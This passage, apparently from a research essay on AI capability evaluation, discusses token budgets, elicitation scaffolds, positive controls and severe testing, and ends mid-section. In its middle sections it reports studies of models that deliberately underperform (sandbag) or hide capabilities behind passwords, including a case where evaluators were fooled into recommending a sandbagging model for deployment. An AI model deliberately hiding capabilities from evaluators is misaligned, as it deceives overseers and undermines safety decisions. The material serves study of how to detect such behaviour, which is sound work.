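Some attempts that reach the token limit fail for reasons that have little to do with it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports on tests by an international network of government AI institutes. The cyber tests used two open models, labelled E and F, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On the Cybench tasks, Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts.

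When the testers doubled the budget to 5 million tokens, the success rate hardly changed. The transcripts suggest that this was because Model E often got stuck and Model F usually gave up long before the limit. In 55% of Model E's attempts, its reasoning at some point barely changed from one step to the next, and it often carried on with a plan that had already failed. When a high share of runs are censored, a larger budget might help, but testers have to try one to find out.

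This evidence is limited because Seah and colleagues tested only a doubling of the budget, whereas AISI needed a fivefold increase to find its extra 8% of tasks. With about 400 attempts at each budget and a success rate near 10%, the test could also have missed a gain of two or three percentage points by chance.

Another model did benefit from a larger budget on a version of the same benchmark. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) capped the cost of each attempt and counted any attempt that exceeded it as a failure. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the Cybench tasks with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. But when the same model investigated attacks by searching security logs, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. So a plateau on one kind of work is poor evidence of a plateau on another, even for the same model.

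Random variation can also look like an effect of the budget. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) varied the limits on steps and tokens for the model nemotron-3-ultra. With the baseline limits, the model solved 21 of 30 problems in the first run and 27 in each of two repeats. Anyone who had run each setting only once would have thought that larger budgets helped, but most of the difference was variation between runs. A limit had stopped the model in 59 of its 71 failures, yet there was no clear sign that a higher limit would have prevented those failures.

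A rising curve can overstate a capability if the test gives the model help that an attacker wouldn't have. In half of their main runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each submission whether its answer was right. In the other half, they said only that they had saved the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Both figures count a run as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later changed its answer.

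All the cyber runs in the study included feedback of this kind. That is fairly realistic for a break-in, but much less so for a laboratory protocol, where success is harder to recognise. However, if a model fails even when it can submit hundreds of answers and learn at once whether each is right, the failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than a failure under ordinary conditions would be.

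### What a plateau is worth

HealthBench seems to be the best example of a real ceiling. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the cap more than 600-fold added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, which it can't do in a medical conversation.

However, hardly any of the HealthBench runs came close to using 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, and at least 99.5% of the HealthBench runs ended that way. The curve has to be flat once every run has ended, so the plateau shows that the models soon began to repeat themselves. It doesn't show what they would have achieved if they had been made to continue, as Kang and colleagues' agents were.

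The plateau also depended on how the tokens were divided between runs. With the pass mark set at the median score, splitting the same total budget between ten separate runs and counting the best result raised the share of tasks a model passed from 50% to 78%. The models could therefore produce better answers than the flat curve suggested, although a user would need some way to recognise the best of the ten.

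On other tasks, splitting the budget into too many runs makes results worse. On TerminalBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget was near the largest tested. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on a puzzle about packing shapes, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat both one long session and ten short ones. A tester who tried only one of these divisions could mistake the level where its results stopped improving for the model's limit.

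Evaluators therefore have to choose between longer runs and more runs because, as AISI notes, they can do fewer runs when each uses more compute. For example, with 500 million tokens they could do ten runs of 50 million tokens or 250 runs of 2 million. If the model succeeds in 30% of long runs and 5% of short ones, both plans will probably reveal the capability. The ten long runs have a 97% chance of at least one success, and the 250 short ones are almost certain to produce one.

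For a task like The Last Ones, all 250 of the short attempts would fail, and the formula for a series of failures would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the success rate. That bound would be correct for attempts of 2 million tokens, but the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. Testers who don't know how long a task takes need at least some runs long enough to finish it.

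A plateau can still be good evidence that a model lacks a capability. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after completing only some of the steps, despite a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Three of the other four models were still improving at their caps, and Mythos Preview levelled off near the top of the scale. The range was therefore solvable, the budget was large enough for other models to finish, and the score included partial progress. The plateau most likely reflects a limit of Sonnet 4.5 itself. However, there were only five runs at the largest budget, all with one simple scaffold, so a more skilled team might have got further with the same number of tokens.

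## How the evaluator's skill and access change the result

A skilled team removes causes of failure unrelated to the capability, and each one it removes raises the detection probability, q. The table lists the main techniques and the false negative each one removes (a failure by a model that has the capability). The examples come from the invented network test.

| What evaluators do | False negative it removes | Example |
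|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt | The model misunderstands the goal | It writes a report on the network's weaknesses and never looks for the string |
| Add tools | The model knows what to do but lacks the means | It needs a program that nobody installed |
| Improve the scaffold | The model loses track of a long task | The software deletes old output, including a password the model had found |
| Read transcripts | Evaluators mistake some other failure for inability | Six attempts ended with the same formatting error |
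| Repair faults | Nobody could have succeeded | The database machine had crashed |
| Consult subject experts | Evaluators set the task up in a way no professional would | An expert notices that the model cannot see whether its commands worked |
| Use a version that doesn't refuse | The model declines to continue | It stops when it realises that the records are private |
| Train the model further | The model has the skill but seldom uses it | It knows the right method but always tries others first |

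Fixing one problem may change little if others remain. Suppose a refusal, a missing tool, a confusing prompt and a scaffold that loses information each have an independent 20% chance of blocking a capable model for a whole campaign. Then q, the chance that the campaign reveals the capability if it is present, is at most 0.8^4, or about 0.41. Fixing one of the four problems raises that ceiling only to 0.51, while fixing three raises it to 0.8. If a reader starts at 50% and there are no false positives, a failed campaign with q at its ceiling lowers the probability of the capability to 37% with no problems fixed, 33% with one fixed and 17% with three fixed.

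Readers often can't tell which of these steps a team took. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning mode was on.

### Two low scores that other teams overturned

Two cases from 2024, involving models that are long out of date, show how much a second team can change a result.

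*CyberSecEval 2* (2024), by Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, reported that language models did poorly at exploiting software flaws, and concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, reran some of the tests. They thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. In Meta's version, the model saw the source code of a flawed program and had to reply at once with the input that would exploit it, in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning.

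The Naptime scaffold let the model reason in writing, browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check whether its answer worked, over up to 16 steps. The table shows scores on the buffer overflow tests, out of 1.00. Where the model had 20 attempts, the score counts its best attempt at each task.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
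|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 Turbo did far better in one attempt with Naptime than in twenty with Meta's prompt. A Naptime attempt uses more computing than a single short reply, so better elicitation doesn't account for all of the improvement. But more replies to Meta's prompt would probably not have closed the gap, because the replies had produced only partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50.

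The two weaker models gained much less, partly because of how the prompt was worded. Meta's prompt never told the model to exploit a vulnerability, and at first neither did Naptime's. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence with that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

On another set of tests, in which the model had to make a program crash, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but better elicitation explains only part of the rise. GPT-4 Turbo's score on one attempt doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when Glazunov and Brand added software that made crashes easier to reproduce, while keeping Meta's prompt. Some programs also had an unintended weakness that made them easy to crash. With that weakness removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 over 20 attempts with Naptime and 0.32 with Meta's prompt. This gain of 0.23 is less than half the headline gain of 0.52,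 so a high score from a second team needs as much checking as the low score it replaces.

The other case is InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level. In March 2024, a Google DeepMind team reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 tasks, or 29%. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported solving 81 of 85, or 95%, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

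Those two figures come from different models. Palisade used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with o1-preview helping to plan, and allowed five attempts per task. Looking at GPT-4o alone gives a fairer comparison. With a scaffold like the benchmark's original one, GPT-4o solved 30% of the tasks in one attempt and 50% in ten. After Palisade's early changes, and still without o1-preview, it solved 83%.

Most of the changes were simple. The agent wrote down its reasoning before each command, and it could see its whole history instead of only the last five steps. Turtayev and colleagues also installed programs that the agent had tried to use and found missing. The final agent had a planning step and 30 turns per task instead of ten. Under the old limit, agents had often found the flag but run out of turns before submitting it.

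Some of the 95% score may come from memorised answers. The agent occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other tasks, and when Turtayev and colleagues told it to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. However, GPT-4o had the same answers memorised when it scored 30%, so they probably don't explain most of its improvement.

Turtayev and colleagues declared InterCode-CTF saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to show differences between the best models. It is now used to test much weaker ones. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it on small models that people can run on their own computers. Evaluations of leading models have shifted to harder tests and real software. Google Project Zero's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how Big Sleep, Naptime's successor, found a flaw in a widely used open-source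 program. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) study flaws that software makers don't yet know about and published flaws that some users haven't yet patched.

By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's fairly simple scaffolds with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Neither product appeared to outperform METR's defaults with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. This suggests that once a scaffold is competent, a more elaborate one may add little, at least on METR's tasks. But scaffolds can still matter a great deal. In Kang and colleagues' study this year, software that kept agents working doubled one model's coverage. Some negative results may therefore hide a gain as large as Naptime's, but it would be wrong to assume that all do.

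### Demands that have nothing to do with the skill

Meta's answer format is an example of what psychologists call a task demand, a difficulty unrelated to the ability a test should measure. Young children may fail a reasoning test because they misunderstand the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

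They measured each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way. In the less demanding test of word prediction, for example, they gave the model a passage without its last word and read off the probability it assigned to the right one. In the more demanding version, they put the passage inside a question that asked which word was most likely to come next. For number puzzles, the model had to write out an answer in the more demanding version and choose one from a list in the other.

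Models generally scored higher with the less demanding method, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This effect of size was statistically significant for number puzzles, word prediction and judgments of grammar, but not for trick questions in which the obvious answer is wrong. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and the less demanding method revealed its abilities earlier.

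A badly designed test may underrate weak models more than strong ones. If a developer's old model scored zero and its new model does well, the old model may have had the dangerous skill all along, and the new one may just cope better with the test's format. A richer scaffold can also be harder to use. Glazunov and Brand noticed that smaller models struggled to chain Naptime's tools together, which may help explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo gained so little.

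Hu and Frank's models were small and had no training in following instructions, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the effect. But formatting can matter for more capable models too. When Turtayev and colleagues removed features from their final agent one at a time, it solved eight fewer tasks without the feature that kept its commands and answers in the right format, and three fewer without the planning step.

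The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the government institutes of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to read transcripts of failed attempts for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. It warns that the company hosting a model may be running a degraded version, such as one compressed to save money. Evaluators can often catch this by first checking whether a few results roughly match published scores.

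### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures many kinds of improvement on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique makes a model trained with an amount of computing C perform as well as a model trained with a larger amount C′ that doesn't use the technique, the gain is C′/C.

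Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance as much as training with more than 5 times the computing would, and some were equivalent to more than 20 times. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to more than 9 times the computing on many benchmarks. Generating 100 answers and having a trained checker pick one was equivalent to more than 26 times on a mathematics benchmark. When a technique required further training, this typically used less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. So an evaluator who omits a technique equivalent to 5 times the computing is in effect testing a model trained with a fifth of the computing, and an attacker may be able to make up the difference cheaply.

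AISI still cited a range of 5 to 20 in 2025, but these estimates are now three years old. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and were not highly confident in any single figure. Many of the models they covered reasoned step by step or used tools only if someone prompted or trained them to. Developers now build both into their models, so a current model already has some of that gain before testing starts. The figures are good evidence that elicitation can make a very large difference, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much a test of a current model misses.

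### Deciding which failures to repair

AISI's July 2025 checklist treats elicitation as part science and part craft. The scientific part has researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and make sure that test answers have not leaked into the tuning. For the craft part, they find and fix egregious failures, check that the model has suitable tools and try prompting techniques that might help. They also record what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. AISI admits that current methods often transfer poorly between models, so a scaffold that worked well with last year's model may not suit its successor.

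METR (2024) proposes that evaluators decide whether a failure should count against the model by looking at its cause. Spurious failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, or an agent that gives up with most of its budget left, have an easy fix that would work for almost any task. Evaluators should correct these even in the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success.

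METR treats a failure as real if it has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to overcome such failures on practice tasks, but must count any that remain in the final test. Other failures involve tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. For instance, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks will make more mistakes. Evaluators can either correct these failures in the final test or treat them as real after a reasonable effort to fix them on the practice tasks.

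METR suggests telling a spurious habit from a real limitation by asking whether an attentive non-expert could spot and correct the problem, and whether the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. In the network test, repeatedly stopping to ask a human for permission would be a spurious habit, while misunderstanding why the attack on the file server had failed would probably be a real limitation.

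Under METR's protocol, elicitation is good enough if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. Meta's buffer overflow scores would have failed this standard. METR recommends having another team try, which is a much better check than asking the original evaluators whether they did enough.

METR described these guidelines as informed guesses. When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the categories behave as expected. The work is also slow. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* estimates that an experienced small team might manage it within a month.

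### What access evaluators need

Outside evaluators often have much less than a month to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A week is usually too short to build a scaffold for the new model or rerun failed tests.

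Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its reasoning, switch off safety filters, use a version without refusal training | Its system prompt and tools, topics in its training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
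| AL2 | Train it further, see the probability of each token | How the developer ran its own tests, and with what settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal workings | Full internal test reports and transcripts, the design of the developer's scaffold | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, refusals need not invalidate a test, and the model's written reasoning can help evaluators distinguish a refusal from inability. At AL2, further training can bring out skills that prompting misses, and token probabilities allow more precise estimates from the same number of runs. At AL3, evaluators can look for internal signs that a model is holding back. They can also see how the developer's own team got its best results, which may help them avoid using a worse scaffold.

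The levels are based on published practice and expert opinion. Charnock and colleagues did not measure how many false negatives each level would prevent, and no outside evaluator had yet tried full internal access on a closed model. The argument for AL1 is still strong, because a refusal is almost no evidence of whether a model has a capability, and only the developer can supply a version of a closed model without refusal training.

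### When tuning goes too far

If evaluators keep adjusting a prompt until the model passes, they may have fitted it to the quirks of the test or given away part of the answer. This is a serious objection to counting a pass as evidence of the capability, but a much less serious one to counting a failure as evidence against it. Suppose heavy tuning raises q, the chance that a model with the capability passes, from 0.3 to 0.9, but also raises the false-positive rate, f, from 0.01 to 0.2. For a reader who starts at 50%, a pass would then raise the probability of the capability to 82% instead of 97%, and a failure would lower it to 11% instead of 41%.

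Evaluators usually guard against overfitting by holding some tasks out of tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends exploring with two to five tasks and, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the total and reporting results only on the remaining 20–30%. A suite of 40 tasks would leave only 8 to 12 for the final test. But if the model fails all 40, evaluators have no reason to ignore its failures on the tuning tasks. Those failures are, if anything, stronger evidence that the capability is absent than failures on the held-out tasks, because the evaluators had adapted the prompt and scaffold to the tuning tasks.

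Tuning can occasionally cause false negatives, because an agent that fits the practice tasks too closely may do worse on new ones. METR suggests also testing a less specialised version if the practice scores are much higher than the final ones.

METR's guidelines also help evaluators distinguish fair help from giving the answer away. Evaluators may tell the model things that are useful on every task, such as the date or how its tools work. If the model fails because it lacks a fact that only one task requires, that counts as a real failure. In the network test, evaluators could explain how to use the scanning programs but not reveal which flaw the file server has.

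*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for separate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with a model, because attackers' abilities differ. Some companies already promise something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for explaining how its elicitation would match that of likely attackers. The developer had linked its elicitation effort to attackers' resources but had not specified those resources or how much computing it would use for further training.

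Even a skilled team with full access has difficulty tuning when the model never succeeds. If every prompt scores zero, the team can't tell from the scores which prompt is better. Evaluators then have to tune on partial progress or on easier tasks, and assume that whatever helps there would also help with the dangerous task.

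## Checking whether a test finds a capability known to be there

When a model fails every task, its scores can't show whether the evaluators' method works. Evaluators can find out by trying the method on a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. Medical laboratories similarly run a test on a sample known to contain the virus. If the result is negative, they stop trusting the test's negative results for patients. The share of positive controls in which a campaign finds the capability is an estimate of the campaign's detection probability, q.

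### Estimating q

Suppose the evaluators in the invented network test obtain ten models that other teams have seen break into similar networks. They run the full campaign of ten attempts on each model under the same conditions, and count a model as detected if at least one attempt succeeds. They detect nine, so the best estimate of q is 0.9.

With only ten controls, luck could account for much of that score. The 95% lower bound is the value of q at which nine or more detections would happen only 5% of the time:

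10 × q^9 × (1 − q) + q^10 = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.61

If the evaluators verify every success, so that f is zero, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 1 − q, which is 0.1 using the estimate of q and about 0.39 using its lower bound. If the capability had a 50% probability before the campaign, the failure lowers that to 9% or 28%, respectively. A reader who wants one figure can use the mean of q. If every value of q seemed equally likely before the controls, the mean after them is 10/12, or 0.83, and the failure lowers the probability from 50% to 14%.

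| Controls detected | Estimate of q | 95% lower bound | 50% falls to (estimate) | 50% falls to (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 9% | 28% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 9% | 14% |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0% | 21% |
| 59 of 59 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% | 5% |

The lower bound matters even when the test detects the capability in every control. If we estimated q directly from ten detections in ten controls, we would get 1 and conclude that a single failed campaign proves the capability absent. Showing with 95% confidence that q is at least 0.95 takes 59 detections in 59 controls, or 590 attempts at ten per campaign.

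Each control should be a different model, because ten campaigns on one model would measure only how reliably the method finds the capability in that model. Ideally, the testers shouldn't know which models are controls, since they may try harder with a model they know has the capability.

### How ecologists decide that a species is absent

The nine detections above and the rates Kaur used to compare testing procedures are invented. Ecologists have measured their detection rates, because they face much the same problem. One sighting proves that a species lives at a site, but seeing none on a visit may only mean that the animals were out of sight.

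In *Inferring the absence of a species*, Kery (2002) analysed 645 visits to 87 sites over five years in search of three European snake species. Sites known to have a species served as positive controls, because any visit there that failed to find it was a miss. Kery used these sites to estimate the chance of a sighting per visit, and then calculated how many visits without a sighting would justify assuming, with 95% probability, that a site was unoccupied.

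| Species | Chance of a sighting per visit, small population | Chance of a sighting per visit, large population | Empty visits needed to rule out a small population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asp viper | 0.23 | 0.70 | 12 |
| Smooth snake | 0.09 | 0.56 | 34 |
| Grass snake | 0.11 | 0.25 | 26 |

Three visits without a sighting would be enough to rule out a large population of asp vipers, but ruling out a small one takes 12. Kery suggests cautiously assuming that a site of unknown status has a small population. A model that barely has a capability is like a small population, so evaluators need some controls that succeed only occasionally.

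The number of visits needed also depends on how thoroughly surveyors search. According to *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes*, seven visits are enough for 95% confidence if surveyors check 95 cover objects (sheets that snakes shelter under) per site. With ten objects, they need 15 visits. By that standard, surveyors had made too few visits to 13 of the 19 sites. They had seen no snakes at six of those 13, and could not yet say whether any lived there.

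The required number of visits is uncertain because it depends on an estimated chance of a sighting. *Using areas of known occupancy to identify sources of variation* reports a chance of 0.207 per visit at territories where white-headed vultures were breeding. At that rate, 95% confidence requires 13 visits without a sighting, but the data are compatible with anything from 9 to 20.

These calculations leave out how likely the species was to be there in the first place. A formula in *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability*, which credits it to Wintle and colleagues, includes this:

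N = [log(α/(1 − α)) − log(γ/(1 − γ))] / log(1 − p)

Here γ is the probability that the species is present before any visits, p is the chance of a sighting per visit, and α is the probability of presence that remains after N empty visits. The formula is Bayes's theorem solved for N. For a small population of asp vipers, lowering the probability of presence to 5% takes 3 empty visits if γ is 10%, 12 if γ is 50%, and 17 if γ is 80%. The amphibian surveys that used the formula estimated γ from ten years of records at 122 ponds, a firmer basis than most priors about AI models have.

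The chance of a sighting in those surveys came from occupancy models, which estimate it together with the share of occupied sites. They can do this because surveyors visit each site several times. If surveyors hear frogs at a pond on two visits out of five, the pond has frogs and they missed them on the other three. Evaluators could learn about q in the same way from models that pass some campaigns and fail others.

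### Recovering capabilities that researchers had hidden

Evaluators may have few or no models known to have a new and dangerous capability. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes what other fields do when real errors are too rare to measure how well people detect them. Software testers plant known faults in a program to see whether their tests catch them, and nuclear reactor operators face simulated emergencies when they renew their qualifications.

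AI researchers have trained models to hide a capability unless the model is given a password. The researchers can use the password to confirm that the capability is there, then measure how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, did this with models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning (further training) on one good demonstration, meaning a correct worked answer, often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer provides much less information to train on.

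Poor demonstrations recovered less, no matter how many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which testers trained the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem arises for any capability where a model is better than the people available to demonstrate it.

Evaluators who can recognise a correct answer but can't write one can reward the model for correct answers instead. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors, as long as the model's initial visible answers were good enough. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the initial answers were so poor that there was rarely anything to reward.

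*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) also tested how well a team of evaluators could find hidden capabilities. One team trained five models, two of which hid capabilities, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and it classified one of the five models correctly. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was hiding capabilities. Prompting had raised Cedar's scores less than those of some models that hid nothing.

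The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. A single correct demonstration of a task restored Cedar's full performance on it. The other model, Oak, hid its ability only on InterCode-CTF, the set of hacking exercises that Palisade used. The team ran out of time before trying a demonstration there, so it missed the hidden ability. Later analysis found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The existence of an effective method therefore doesn't raise q unless the evaluators use it.

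Taylor and colleagues also trained the models not to refuse harmful requests. This recovered nothing, although it had worked in some earlier experiments, including those in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). For that paper, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built their own models with hidden capabilities, including a type designed to resist elicitation. Taylor and colleagues cite the paper and Greenblatt's study as evidence that training on a few examples is effective.

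Results on the same models look less consistent in a later paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026). The table shows each method's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options would score about 25%. Each type of model came in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

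| Method | Ordinary type, base | Ordinary type, instruction-trained | Resistant type, base | Resistant type, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
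| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

No method was best on all four models. An evaluator who relied on worked examples would have found the capability in the ordinary type but might have concluded that the resistant type was guessing. Fine-tuning had been very effective in the other experiments, but it did worse than prompting on the ordinary type. This may be partly because the questions were multiple-choice, a format that needed many demonstrations in Greenblatt and colleagues' study. The most consistent method was Niyigaba and colleagues' own, which adjusts a few of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words.

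### Modifying the model instead of the prompt

Evaluators can also change a model to estimate what prompts alone might reveal. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter model with considerable knowledge of hazardous biology. They applied eight techniques meant to remove that knowledge, and collected 65 versions of the model from different techniques and stages of training. They then tried 11 ways to bring the knowledge back. Five searched for effective prompts, and six changed the model's weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

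The original model answered 70% of the test questions correctly. After the most successful removal technique, it answered 26% correctly, which is close to guessing. The best prompt raised this only to 28%, but the best modification raised it to 66%. Evaluators who tried only prompts would have had good reason to think the knowledge was gone. The fine-tuning required little training, at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

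On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt methods. Che and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with a private prompt-based method from AISI, which most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 versions. It therefore usually gave a conservative estimate of what prompts could elicit, erring toward overstatement. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building to withstand several times its intended load.

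If a model fails even after fine-tuning, it will therefore probably fail with prompts alone, which is useful to know if the public can reach the model only through prompts. But the AISI comparison had five exceptions to this rule, and all 65 versions came from one small model, so the rule may be less reliable for other models.

It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has revealed a capability or taught it. One of Taylor and colleagues' tests was noughts and crosses against an opponent that always replied in the same way. After one demonstration, most models, including honest ones, won nearly every game because they could copy the winning moves. Like heavy prompt tuning, this is a reason to doubt successful elicitation, but not failed elicitation.

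### Why controls can overstate q

A planted capability may be easier to find than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models had trained specifically in the skills they later hid, which may have made those skills easier to elicit. In an experiment with very small models, capabilities hidden from the start of training took two to four times as much data to recover as those hidden later. Taylor and colleagues add that a model hiding a capability for its own reasons might adapt to resist elicitation. They also caution that their study, with ten models (five in a practice game and five in the main one) and one team of evaluators, was too small to estimate detection rates.

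Natural controls have a similar bias. Evaluators know that a model has a capability only because somebody has elicited it, so a model whose capability nobody has managed to elicit never becomes a control. Likewise, ecologists know that a site is occupied because someone has seen the animal there, and these may be the sites where the animal is easiest to see.

The control model's strength also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on AISI's Zero Energy range proves that the range can be solved, but it is a poor guide to how likely the test is to detect a model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts.

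An older model can be a poor stand-in for a newer one, because the same method may affect them very differently. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested unmodified models that they had instructed to do badly on a general knowledge test. Five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27% to 73%, but raised Llama-3.3-70B's only from 17% to 20%. Fine-tuning a small add-on with four demonstrations brought Qwen to 57% and Llama to 74%. Evaluators who had used only Qwen as a control would have chosen worked examples over fine-tuning and missed most of what Llama could do.

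A control for one task is also weak evidence about another. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, because it hid its abilities broadly. Oak hid only its hacking ability, and training it on other tasks made almost no difference to its hacking score. Similarly, in the snake surveys, twelve empty visits are enough to rule out a small population of asp vipers but would miss a small population of smooth snakes about a third of the time.

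### When a control fails

An estimate of 0.9 for q already accounts for one miss in ten controls. If a campaign misses all five of its controls, however, the best estimate of q is zero, and its failure on a new model is no evidence that the capability is absent. Even at the 95% upper bound for q, which is 0.45, the failure would lower a 50% prior only to 35%. The evaluators should set the negative result aside and report that they have not tested for the capability. A verified success by the new model would still count as evidence that it has the capability.

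*Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark for the software that runs coding agents, uses such a rule in its scoring. In one test, the software passes if the contents of a file outside its workspace never reach the model. It could pass only because the file was unreadable for an unrelated reason, so a control opens the same file with a different tool. If the control fails, the pass is uninformative, and the benchmark records a failure. In a capability evaluation, evaluators should instead record no result when a control fails, because they would have no more reason to record the capability as present than as absent.

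The evaluators in Taylor and colleagues' experiment used a probe, a simple classifier meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. To check it, they told the models to underperform by increasing amounts and looked for a rise in the probe's score. The score didn't rise for one model, Oak, so they disregarded the probe for that model. Later analysis confirmed that the probe scored Oak no higher when it was hiding its ability than when it wasn't.

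If evaluators can find and fix the fault, they need to rerun both the controls and the test of the new model. If they keep adjusting the method until the controls pass, they will have fitted it to those particular models and will need fresh controls to estimate q. They should also run the controls on the same machines and at about the same time as the real test, because a server that worked for the controls in March may have crashed by the test in June.

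## What severe testing asks of a claim that a model cannot do something

Evaluators who run positive controls are checking whether their test could have proved them wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper applied this standard to science in general, holding that observations support a theory only if they come from a severe test, meaning a serious attempt to refute it. In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's later statistical version, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. That probability is the severity of the test for that claim.

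### Mayo's two conditions

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, set two conditions for a claim to pass a severe test:

1. The data agree with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with it less well.

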